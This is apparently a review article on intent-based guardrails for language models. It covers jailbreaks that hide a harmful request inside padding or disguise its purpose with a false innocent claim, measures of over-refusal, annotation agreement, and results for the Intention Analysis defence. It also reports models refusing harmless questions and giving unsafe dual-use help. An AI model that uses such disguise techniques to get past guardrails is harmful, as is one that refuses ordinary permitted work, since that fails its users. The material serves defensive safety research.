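# Intent-based guardrails for language models: how they work, what they stop, and whether they hold when intent is disguised

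## What intent-based guardrails are and what they are meant to stop

A guardrail for a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is a safety check, inside or outside the model, that decides whether a request or an answer may pass. An intent-based guardrail works out what the user is trying to achieve before it decides whether the model may answer. Intent here means the user's goal as far as it can be inferred from the available text, which is usually only a few lines from a stranger.

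Researchers turned to intent because filters that judge wording kept missing harmful requests inside stories, role-play or other added text. Prompts that get a harmful answer past a model's defences are called jailbreaks.

### Where a guardrail sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts guardrails by when they intervene. Some check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and can block it there, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. Early versions of these checks measured perplexity, a score of how improbable a string of text is to a language model. They caught little besides attacks that append gibberish to a request. Later versions classify the meaning of the whole prompt, and the most recent ones use a language model to reason about what the prompt is for.

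A check inside the model runs while the model computes. It examines either hidden states, the numbers passed from layer to layer, or gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the model's parameters would change the output. This requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot add such a check to a commercial model that offers only a chat window or a remote interface.

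An output check reads the model's answer once it is finished. This helps catch jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to end in harmful output, however innocent the prompt looked. The check adds delay because it has to wait for the answer. It also cannot settle dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful goals, as when a locked-out tenant and a burglar need the same instructions for opening a jammed lock.

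Wang and colleagues write all of these guardrails as one function that takes the prompt, the answer or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". On "block", a stock refusal replaces the answer. A jailbreak then succeeds only if the function returns "allow" and the model's answer meets the attacker's harmful objective. So the attacker has to get past both the guardrail and whatever the model learned in training about refusing.

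### Two errors of judging wording

One student asks a language model, "How do I smash tomorrow's chemistry exam?" Another asks, "My teacher keeps tomorrow's chemistry exam on her laptop. How could I have a quiet look at it?" A filter that searches for violent words blocks the first question because it contains "smash", even though the student only wants to revise, and allows the second, which asks for help with cheating.

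Stopping the student who wants to revise is an example of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made by changing the harmless questions as little as possible. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) with "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, running with the standing instructions Meta originally supplied, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. These percentages are for 2023 models and should not be read as describing current ones.

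Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. That fits most of their cases but perhaps not all. Llama 2 refused outright 24 of 25 questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as video games, though most of its replies showed that it had registered the setting. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in a game while mentioning that this was a game. Registering the context and acting on it seem to be separate steps, so a guardrail could infer intent correctly and still fail to act on it.

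Loosening the filter doesn't solve the problem either. Without a safety instruction, a small model from the French company Mistral refused almost no harmless questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction reduced the unsafe answers but raised outright refusals of harmless questions from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Jailbreaks exploit the opposite error, letting the cheat through. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* that jailbreaks typically hide a harmful question in a complicated but inoffensive scenario, which draws the model's attention away from the question. One defence they compared was a plain input check, in which the model judges whether a prompt is harmful. On Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, this check cut the success rate of gibberish attacks from 87% to 3%, but one collection of scenario-based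 prompts succeeded 98.8% of the time with or without it. On Llama 2, the same check stopped that collection completely, so the weakness lies partly in the model that does the judging.

Fixed rules have a similar gap. *Lattice* (2026) proposes guardrails that add new rules based on the failures they encounter. It reports that programmable rule toolkits and moderation models handle risks their designers listed in advance, but have gaps when users paraphrase their intent or spread it over a long dialogue. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trace both errors to the same cause, which is that harm often depends on the user's goal and surface form is an unreliable guide to that goal.

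### Where intent recognition comes from

The idea is much older than language models. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) set out to explain why people so often respond to a speaker's goal instead of the literal words. For example, a customer asks a clerk, "Where are the steaks?", and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them.

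Their theory treats an utterance as a step in the speaker's plan, which the hearer reconstructs using rules. One rule is roughly that if the hearer believes the speaker wants to do something, the hearer may plausibly conclude that the speaker wants its effects. Several rules can apply at once and none guarantees a true conclusion, so heuristics rank the candidates by plausibility. Perrault and Allen tested a program of this kind by having it simulate an information clerk at a railway station. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) gives a typical exchange from the transcripts that Allen studied at a Toronto station. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk answers, "3:15 at gate 7." The traveller didn't ask for the gate, but the clerk worked out that the traveller meant to board the train and would need it.

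All this assumes a speaker who wants to be understood. For Perrault and Allen, a request succeeds only if the speaker intends the hearer to recognise the intention behind it. Blaylock calls this intended recognition and distinguishes it from keyhole recognition, where the observed person does not know or does not care that anyone is watching. In a footnote he adds a third case, where the person actively tries to thwart recognition, and says that very little research existed on it.

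Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, modelled a computer intruder who hides some of his steps. Their program infers the hidden steps from what it observes. If someone breaks in and the event logs later vanish, for example, it infers an unseen clean-up step in between. In their worked example, theft and vandalism remain equally likely because the same visible steps fit both plans. The program also assumes that every observation it receives is true, so it cannot yet handle an opponent who plants false evidence. Geib and Goldman concede that with hostile agents "this assumption must be questioned", and give the example of a report of massing troops, which an analyst has to verify before drawing conclusions from it.

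Zhang and colleagues cite Allen and Perrault's 1980 work when they propose intent recognition as a defence against jailbreaks. The borrowing is natural, but the original method was meant to help cooperative travellers, and some users of language models lie.

### Hiding a request and disguising its goal

The gap that Geib and Goldman left has a close parallel in language-model safety. A content-level jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text so that the guardrail fails to recognise it. For example, the student might put the question about the teacher's laptop in the middle of a ten-page school play. A guardrail that ignores the play will still find the question.

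Intent manipulation makes a harmful request appear to have an innocent goal. Now the student claims to be the teacher, locked out of her own laptop the evening before the exam. The request is not hidden, and a real teacher might send exactly the same message, so closer reading helps only if the story contradicts itself. The guardrail has to decide whether to accept the claim, or how much help to give someone whose claim it cannot check.

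The literature draws this distinction loosely. Wang and colleagues describe "implicit jailbreaks" as disguising malicious intent, but they include methods that only make the text harder to read and don't give the request an innocent purpose. Ferrao and colleagues list fiction, role-play, educational framing and long narratives as places to hide a malicious request, although a long narrative is padding and an educational framing is a claim about why the user is asking. Real prompts often mix the two. Still, a guardrail that does well against "disguised" requests may have been tested only on hidden ones, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the test included.

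### Three designs

The simplest design has a language model state the intent of a prompt first. In the Intention Analysis method of Zhang and colleagues, the model that answers the user writes down the essential intention of the query, then uses that statement when replying. SelfDefend, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues survey, instead uses a separate check that summarises the intention of a prompt and then judges whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Neither method needs new training data on intent, but both add computation to every request.

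Another design uses a guard model, a separate model trained to label requests or answers as safe or harmful. Most guard models go straight from prompt to label. Ferrao and colleagues train theirs on triples of prompt, human-written intent and label, so that it produces the intent before the label. When the label is wrong, a developer can see whether the model misread the intent or read it correctly but misjudged the harm. Reasoning at length takes time, so *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard model on intent-driven reasoning but has it skip the reasoning when it runs.

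The remaining design infers intent from the model's internal signals. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, looks for patterns that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while the model processes the text. It needs no written statement of intent and can add little delay, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the statistical patterns it detects may not correspond to the user's goal.

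### How to measure a guardrail

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. The guardrail blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 20 harmful requests that get through, the model refuses 8 and answers 12. The table compares this guardrail with one that blocks everything.

| Measure | Meaning | Example guardrail | Blocks everything |
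|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful requests that the guardrail blocks | 80/100 = 80% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 80/90 = 89% | 100/200 = 50% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless lookalikes that the guardrail blocks | 10/100 = 10% | 100% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer | 12/100 = 12% | 0% |

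F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), calculated here for the label "harmful", as in Ferrao and colleagues' results. The right-hand column shows why no single figure is enough to judge a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks every request is useless, yet it has an attack success rate of zero and an F1 of 0.67 on this evenly split test. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of requests that are harmful, which is far lower in ordinary traffic than in a test set.

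Attack success rate depends on how answers are judged to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers to one collection of jailbreaks, and searched the answers to the others for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A phrase search counts a confused, useless reply as a successful attack if it contains no refusal phrase. Some evaluations instead measure the share of attack prompts that the guardrail lets through. In the example, that would be 20% rather than 12%, because this measure doesn't account for the model's own refusals.

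The choice of attack prompts matters at least as much. A fixed test uses prompts that nobody designed against the defence in question, typically a published collection. In an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's task as a search over all possible prompts P for the highest probability of a harmful answer. With a guardrail in front of the model, the quantity to maximise becomes

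Pr[the guardrail allows P, and the model's answer to P is harmful].

A fixed test averages this probability over a list written beforehand. That average cannot exceed the maximum and may be far below it. An adaptive test searches for the maximum but can also miss it, so even a good adaptive result is a lower bound on what a more skilled or patient attacker would achieve. The obvious way to adapt an attack to an intent-based guardrail is to make the request appear to have an innocent goal, so intent manipulation is the natural adaptive test of the approach.

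## How well people and models read intent from a prompt

Developers who train or score an intent-based guardrail mostly rely on people who read a prompt and write down what they think the user wanted. If those people often disagree, the guardrail learns from inconsistent examples and its scores become hard to interpret.

### Labelling difficult prompts by hand

The most direct evidence comes from AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), a dataset that Ferrao and colleagues built for training guard models. They started from WildGuardMix, an existing set of prompts labeled safe or harmful, and looked for prompts whose wording is a poor guide to whether they are harmful. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts that the classifiers rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Of these, 70.1% have WildGuardMix's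 "adversarial" label, which roughly means they are written in the style of a jailbreak.

Six students with bachelor's degrees and some coursework in language processing labelled the prompts in October 2025. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, then rated it "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". Each prompt typically took just under a minute. Their instructions were to describe the underlying goal and leave out the jailbreak technique, to use only the prompt, and not to assume motives the text didn't support.

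So an annotator who finds the question about the teacher's laptop in the middle of a school play should write down the question and ignore the play. But if the user claims to be the teacher, the instructions give the annotator little reason to doubt it. The AIMS labels record apparent intent, so they can help a guardrail find a hidden request but are much less useful against a convincing false purpose.

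The students produced 1,946 annotations. Ferrao and colleagues removed 222, mainly because an annotator had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label. That left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, and 225 of those prompts had gone to more than one annotator. The agreement figures therefore leave out some of the most ambiguous prompts.

### How far the annotators agreed

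After Ferrao and colleagues merged the four ratings into "safe" and "harmful", the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. People usually call a kappa of 0.55 moderate agreement.

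Correcting for chance agreement matters because raw agreement can look excellent when nearly every item gets the same label. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) asked two annotators whether 200 reworded prompts kept the intent of the originals.

| | Annotator 2: same intent | Annotator 2: different intent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: same intent | 175 | 15 |
| Annotator 1: different intent | 7 | 3 |

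The two annotators agreed on 178 of 200 items, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.89. But annotator 1 answered "same" 95% of the time and annotator 2 did so 91% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.869. Kappa is then 0.021 ÷ 0.131, or about 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute the low kappa to the shortage of "different" answers rather than to substantive disagreement. That seems fair for their main claim that most rewordings kept the intent. However, at least one annotator answered "different" for 25 of the rewordings, and both did for only three of them.

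AIMS has a more even mix of labels. If the annotators used "safe" and "harmful" about equally often, p_e is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to 77.5% raw agreement, so two annotators would disagree on a little more than one prompt in five. Ferrao and colleagues report that most of the disagreements are between neighbouring points on the scale. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbours, and a guardrail that has to allow or block each prompt must treat them differently.

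By a rough calculation, even a guardrail that always found the correct label would score only about 87% against one annotator's answers. Suppose every prompt has a correct label and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.775, which gives e ≈ 0.13. The AIMS validation and test sets have only one annotator per prompt, because Ferrao and colleagues put all the prompts with several annotations into the training set. On such data, a lead of two or three points over another guardrail is weak evidence of better judgement.

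The students' labels matched the WildGuardMix labels for 72.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%), and Ferrao and colleagues infer that disguise misleads automated labelling more than it misleads people. Some of the mismatch must come from the students' own mistakes, but under the same rough assumptions, their 13% error rate can't explain all of it. The WildGuardMix labels would also have to be wrong on about 20% of these prompts.

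A training comparison supports the same conclusion. When Ferrao and colleagues replaced the original labels with the students' labels and changed nothing else, the guard model's average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. This small gain suggests that the new labels are somewhat better, but both sets could still be quite noisy.

### Comparing descriptions of intent

The students' one-sentence descriptions are harder to compare than their labels. Ferrao and colleagues used a model to convert each description into a vector, then calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. Students' descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62 to each other and 0.50 to descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that asking a model to state the intent of a difficult prompt doesn't reliably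 recover the user's goal.

That may be right for this model, but the measure is crude. The students worked from shared instructions, which could make their sentences more alike whether or not they understood the prompts better. Cosine similarity can also miss the one word that matters. "See yesterday's exam paper" and "see tomorrow's exam paper" would probably score as nearly identical, although only the second suggests cheating.

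Ferrao and colleagues had two people directly compare 100 pairs of intent descriptions, each with one written by a model and one by a student. The two raters agreed on whether to reject the model's description in 80% of cases (kappa 0.60). Gemma-3-27B, which Ferrao and colleagues later used to judge intents during training, agreed with one rater in 74% of cases and with the other in 66% (kappa 0.48 and 0.32). So a guard model that learns from this judge learns a standard of faithful intent closer to one rater's than the other's.

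Even a reasonable summary of a prompt may leave out the reason for its label. One student summarised a prompt as a request for a comedy sketch about refugees and rated it "uncertain harmful". Nothing in the summary is harmful, so the reason is presumably in the prompt itself, which asks for a sketch that uses misdirection and only seems to be about refugees. A guard model that judged the summary alone would not have this information.

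### Same intent, different words

Kunievsky and Evans wanted to know whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. On their definition, a model comprehends intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers, and prompts with different intents produce different distributions. Real models only approximate this, so Kunievsky and Evans split the variation in a model's answers into parts. For a numerical answer v, scaled so that its total variance is 1, the parts are:

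- **Intent sensitivity**, Var(E[v | intent]), is how much the average answer changes when the intent changes.
- **Articulation sensitivity**, E[Var(E[v | prompt] | intent)], is how much the average answer changes when only the wording changes.
- **Model uncertainty**, E[Var(v | prompt)], is how much the answers vary when the model receives the same prompt repeatedly.

The parts add up to 1. The overall index is the harmonic mean of IS and IS ÷ (IS + AS), where IS is intent sensitivity and AS is articulation sensitivity. The index is high only if intent accounts for much of the total variation and for more of it than wording does.

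For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions on everyday subjects such as transport and personal finance, with 12 variants of each. One question is how many bicycles cross a main bridge per hour, and its variants change the time or type of day. Kunievsky and Evans produced ten wordings of each question by translating it through several languages and back into English. They put every version to five open models 25 times each and collected about 1.77 million answers.

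On the bicycle question, the smallest model, LLaMA with 3 billion parameters, had an intent sensitivity of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.93. Its answers covered much the same range whatever the time of day. LLaMA with 70 billion parameters did far better on a question about waiting times, where it scored 0.76 for intent, 0.14 for wording and 0.09 for uncertainty.

On average, intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in output for the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The improvement then levelled off, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored only modestly above a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The larger models also reacted more to wording, so they were more sensitive to the prompt in general, not just to its intent. Kunievsky and Evans don't present these results as a scaling law, because the two model families also differ in training.

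One of their side experiments is closer to what a guardrail does. The models approved or rejected loan applications, and for each applicant only the wording of the instructions changed. The two Gemma models based their decisions mostly on the applicant's details. So did the largest LLaMA, but some wordings still noticeably shifted its decisions.

The main limitation for guardrails is that Kunievsky and Evans define intent as what the user wants the model to say. Under this definition, the locked-out tenant and the burglar have the same intent, despite their very different purposes. A high score is evidence that a model isn't easily swayed by rewording, which helps against some content-level jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the model can tell the tenant from the burglar. A model could also misread everyone in the same way and still score well, because the index measures consistency, not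 correctness.

### Judging by intent alone

Some moderation policies make intent an explicit rule. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether models can apply such a rule separately from other concerns. They had four models judge the same texts under three policies, one at a time. Under the intention policy, a text is unsafe if its author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or pressures others into it. The other two policies cover explicit language and usable instructions, respectively.

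The table shows each model's recall on public online comments (Civil Comments) and real conversations with a chatbot (ToxicChat). "Original" refers to each dataset's own labels, which mix several kinds of harm.

| Model | Comments, original | Comments, intention | Chatbot, original | Chatbot, intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
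| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The drop doesn't appear on every dataset. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, recall under the intention policy was between 0.80 and 0.90. A model can also reach high recall by flagging too much. Qwen caught 87% of the harmful chatbot texts, but its accuracy across all the chatbot texts was only 62%.

The models had particular trouble separating harmful intent from usable instructions. Someone who asks how to commit a murder and escape punishment expresses harmful intent but gives no instructions, so the text is unsafe under the policy that judges intent and safe under the one that judges instructions. Llama flagged it under both. The four models got both answers right for only 6% to 17% of the ToxicChat texts on which the two policies should give different answers. Flipping a coin for each answer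 would get both right 25% of the time. A model told to judge intent may instead be rating how dangerous the text looks overall.

The strength of this evidence depends on the reference labels, which came from a model. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and a formula turned the scores into labels. The formula labels a text harmful in intent if its scores for harmful subject matter and the author's approval are both above 3, and the approval score is more than 2 points higher than the score for the author's critical or neutral distance. Five human annotators checked 200 texts. On intent, they agreed with one another 71% of the time and with the formula 80% of the time. Part of that difference comes from how "uncertain" answers were counted. If one annotator answered "uncertain" and another answered "safe", that counted as a disagreement, but the comparison with the formula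 left out "uncertain" answers.

The low recall on public comments is a less reliable result than the failure to separate intent from instructions. Gemini missed 75% of the harmful comments but was still 92% accurate, so at most about one comment in nine was harmful in intent, and a modest number of wrong reference labels could explain many of the misses. Zhang, Peng and Loftin deliberately gave the human check many cases where intent and instructions differ, and the annotators' majority vote matched the formula on 84% of texts for intent and 98% for instructions.

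### Same task, different purpose

Cases like the tenant and the burglar need a test that keeps the task fixed and changes the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A set about the exam might have a teacher asking how to protect the exam papers on her laptop, a user asking how exam papers leak, and a student asking how to get hold of them. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered them, and four students checked the results.

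Twenty models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Let S(i,t) be 1 if the answer to version t in set i is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. With N sets of three versions each,

Mean Safety = (1 / 3N) × Σᵢ Σₜ S(i,t)

Triplet Safety = (1 / N) × Σᵢ Πₜ S(i,t)

The product is 1 only if all three answers in a set are safe, so the model fails the whole set if even one answer is unsafe. Suppose two models each answer ten sets, and each gives six unsafe answers out of 30.

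| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the unsafe answers fall | One in each of six sets | Two in each of three sets |
| Mean Safety | 24/30 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Triplet Safety | 4/10 = 40% | 7/10 = 70% |

Model B is more consistent but may not be better at reading intent. If its unsafe answers are to the dual-use and malicious versions, it helps openly malicious users with three tasks. Model A might fail only on dual-use versions and never help a user who admits to a harmful goal. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on both measures without reading intent.

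For this reason Uppaal and colleagues also measure utility, which is an answer's helpfulness scored from 0 to 1, or set to 0 if the answer is unsafe. The table gives results for some of the models. "Spread" is the gap between the most and least useful answers to five wordings of the same dual-use request.

| Model | Mean utility, all versions | Utility, dual-use version | Spread, all answers | Spread, safe answers only |
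|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety. Across the models, requests for plans and procedures had higher Triplet Safety than requests for explanations and troubleshooting. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations can reveal harmful mechanisms or weak points without looking like instructions.

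Wording still mattered a good deal when the purpose stayed the same. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models varied very little in how much help their safe answers gave, so most of their variation came from switching between safe and unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also varied considerably in how much help its safe answers gave.

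Answering in general terms didn't make answers reliably safe. When models stayed on the risky topic but avoided detail, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, it judged 19% unsafe. This matters for safe-completion training, which teaches models to help as far as they can without enabling harm.

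Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests that they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail the first time. Llama 2 showed the opposite mismatch when it refused video-game questions that it recognised as harmless.

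All these results depend on grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models being graded. Uppaal and colleagues compared its grades with those of four people on 120 answers from one Llama model. The grades were close on benign and malicious requests, but on dual-use requests Claude rated harm 0.71 points lower than the people did, on a scale from 0 to 3. If it is equally lenient with other models, the true share of unsafe dual-use answers is probably higher than reported.

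The benchmark tests only the models' own answers, so it doesn't show how well a separate guard model would sort the same prompts. The malicious versions also make their purpose clear. A real user with the same goal could send the benign version instead, and a model that scored perfectly on the benchmark would give that user full help.

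## Asking the model to state the intent first: tests on known jailbreaks

A guardrail can be useful even if it sometimes misidentifies intent. A model that has to state the user's goal before answering might detect a hidden harmful question and refuse. Intention Analysis, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in January 2024, was an early test of this idea. It adds two instructions and a second call to the model.

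### How Intention Analysis works

When a student hides a question about the teacher's laptop in a ten-page school play, the software calls the model twice. In the first call, it puts an instruction in front of the whole prompt, telling the model to identify the essential intention "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality", to begin with a set phrase, and not to answer the question yet. The model might reply that the user wants to see an exam paper before the exam. In the second call, the model receives this entire exchange, plus an instruction to answer the original prompt in light of its intention while keeping to its safety rules.

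Zhang and colleagues write the two calls as

R₁ = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr)

R₂ = LLM(P_sys, I_rec ⊕ P_usr, R₁, I_ct)

P_sys is the developer's standing instructions and P_usr is the user's prompt. I_rec is the instruction to state the intention, I_ct is the instruction to give the final answer, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. R₁ is the stated intention and R₂ is the final answer.

P_usr appears in both lines, so when the model writes the answer, its input still contains the whole play along with the stated intention. Both instructions also remind the model about safety, which makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the intent step alone.

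### The original results

Zhang and colleagues ran fixed tests on eight chat models, using published jailbreak collections and automatically generated attacks. The table gives average attack success rates over four or five kinds of attack, depending on the model. "Safety reminder" is another defence, which reminds the model to behave responsibly but doesn't ask about intent.

| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Intention Analysis | Seconds per prompt, without and with Intention Analysis |
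|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.85% | 10.2 / 17.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 1.11% | 15.1 / 22.1 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 2.92% | 14.3 / 19.2 |
| MPT-30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.34% | 141.5 / 223.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.40% | 3.73% | 168.0 / 198.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.5% | 1.03% | 0.03% | 16.0 / 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.8% | 0.13% | 0.06% | 7.4 / 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.78% | 0.16% | 6.1 / 8.3 |

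The second call added between two and seven seconds per prompt on most models, and far more on the two largest open ones, which already ran slowly on the researchers' hardware. Merging both steps into one call removed the delay. On one collection of jailbreaks, 1.1% of attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded with either version. On ChatGLM-6B, the merged version did much worse, with 39.0% of attacks succeeding, compared with 6.1% for the two-call version.

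Zhang and colleagues tested how the method affected answers to ordinary requests by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-3-8B won 78.8% of these comparisons without Intention Analysis and 69.6% with it. DeepSeek-67B's win rate fell from 86.4% to 78.6%. Win rates for the other six models changed less, ranging from a 3.7-point fall for GPT-3.5 to a 2.1-point rise for Vicuna-13B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while scores for truthfulness rose slightly.

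Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness. That seems too generous for Llama-3-8B, which lost nine points of helpfulness and gained almost no safety beyond what the reminder gave it. The helpfulness tests also used ordinary questions, so they are a poor measure of over-refusal.

### How much the stated intent contributes

To test whether the protection depends on stating the intent correctly, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the stated intents with a blank placeholder or random tokens. Attack success rose with the share replaced, but even when every intent was replaced it stayed below 10%, far lower than without a defence.

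So a correct intent helps, but most of the benefit remains without one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the format of the exchange, citing research in which models learned almost as well from examples with random labels as from correctly labeled ones. The safety reminders in both instructions could also explain much of the remaining benefit. A better test than random tokens would keep the two calls and the reminders but replace the question about intent with a neutral task.

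The comparison with the plain safety reminder comes closest to that test. On Vicuna-7B, attack success was 48.0% with the reminder and 2.85% with Intention Analysis, so the two-call procedure clearly does something that a reminder alone doesn't. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.13% and 0.06%. The whole difference comes from one collection of jailbreaks, where the rates were 0.63% and 0.31%. On all 1,560 prompts in that collection, this would be about ten harmful answers with the reminder and five with Intention Analysis.

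Llama-3-8B also refused almost every jailbreak during the first call instead of stating the intent as instructed. A refusal can still name the harmful goal, but refusing at this stage isn't the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues meant to test. These prompts also leave so few successful attacks to prevent that they can't show whether the intent step helps a model with better safety training.

Zhang and colleagues report that several other models recognised the intent of nearly 100% of jailbreaks. However, they counted a recognition as successful if the reply began with the set phrase, which mostly measures whether the model followed the format. They say that models that began this way did go on to analyse the intention successfully. Even among models with recognition rates near 100%, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. When the larger Vicuna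 stated intents for the smaller one, results improved slightly on one collection and got slightly worse on another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Intention Analysis works because stating the intent suppresses the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak. They tested this only on Vicuna-13B, by analyzing its attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. With Intention Analysis, attention to the jailbreak text was lower in both calls and in every layer, and attention to the user's intent was higher.

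This fits their explanation, but attention is divided across the whole input, so adding almost any text could reduce the share that goes to the jailbreak. Neutral text of the same length would be a useful control here too.

### Problems with the scoring

For all but one collection, Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases, which include the single words "illegal" and "unethical". Intention Analysis includes an instruction to think about legality and ethics, which probably makes those words more common in the model's answers. An answer that called a scheme illegal and then explained how to carry it out would count as a successful defence.

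This can't explain the whole improvement, because attack success also fell on the remaining collection, where GPT-3.5 graded the answers and agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. It dropped from 48.4% to 3.4% on Vicuna-7B and from 29.0% to 5.5% on ChatGLM-6B.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Most date from 2023, and Vicuna, where the gains were largest, had no safety training based on human feedback. Zhang and colleagues say the method still needs validation on more advanced models.

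### Re-tests on newer models

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) re-tested Intention Analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, with less favourable results. Both models are newer than most of those in the original tests but well behind current ones. The table shows attack success rates for the one-call and two-call versions.

| Kind of attack | Llama-3.1-8B, one call | Llama-3.1-8B, two calls | Qwen-2.5-14B, one call | Qwen-2.5-14B, two calls |
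|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish added to the request | 4.7% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Simple rewriting | 3.7% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 19.7% | 5.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Long disguising text (AutoDAN) | 18.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Long disguising text (GPTFuzz) | 15.3% | 8.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Harmful request mixed with harmless ones | 12.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |

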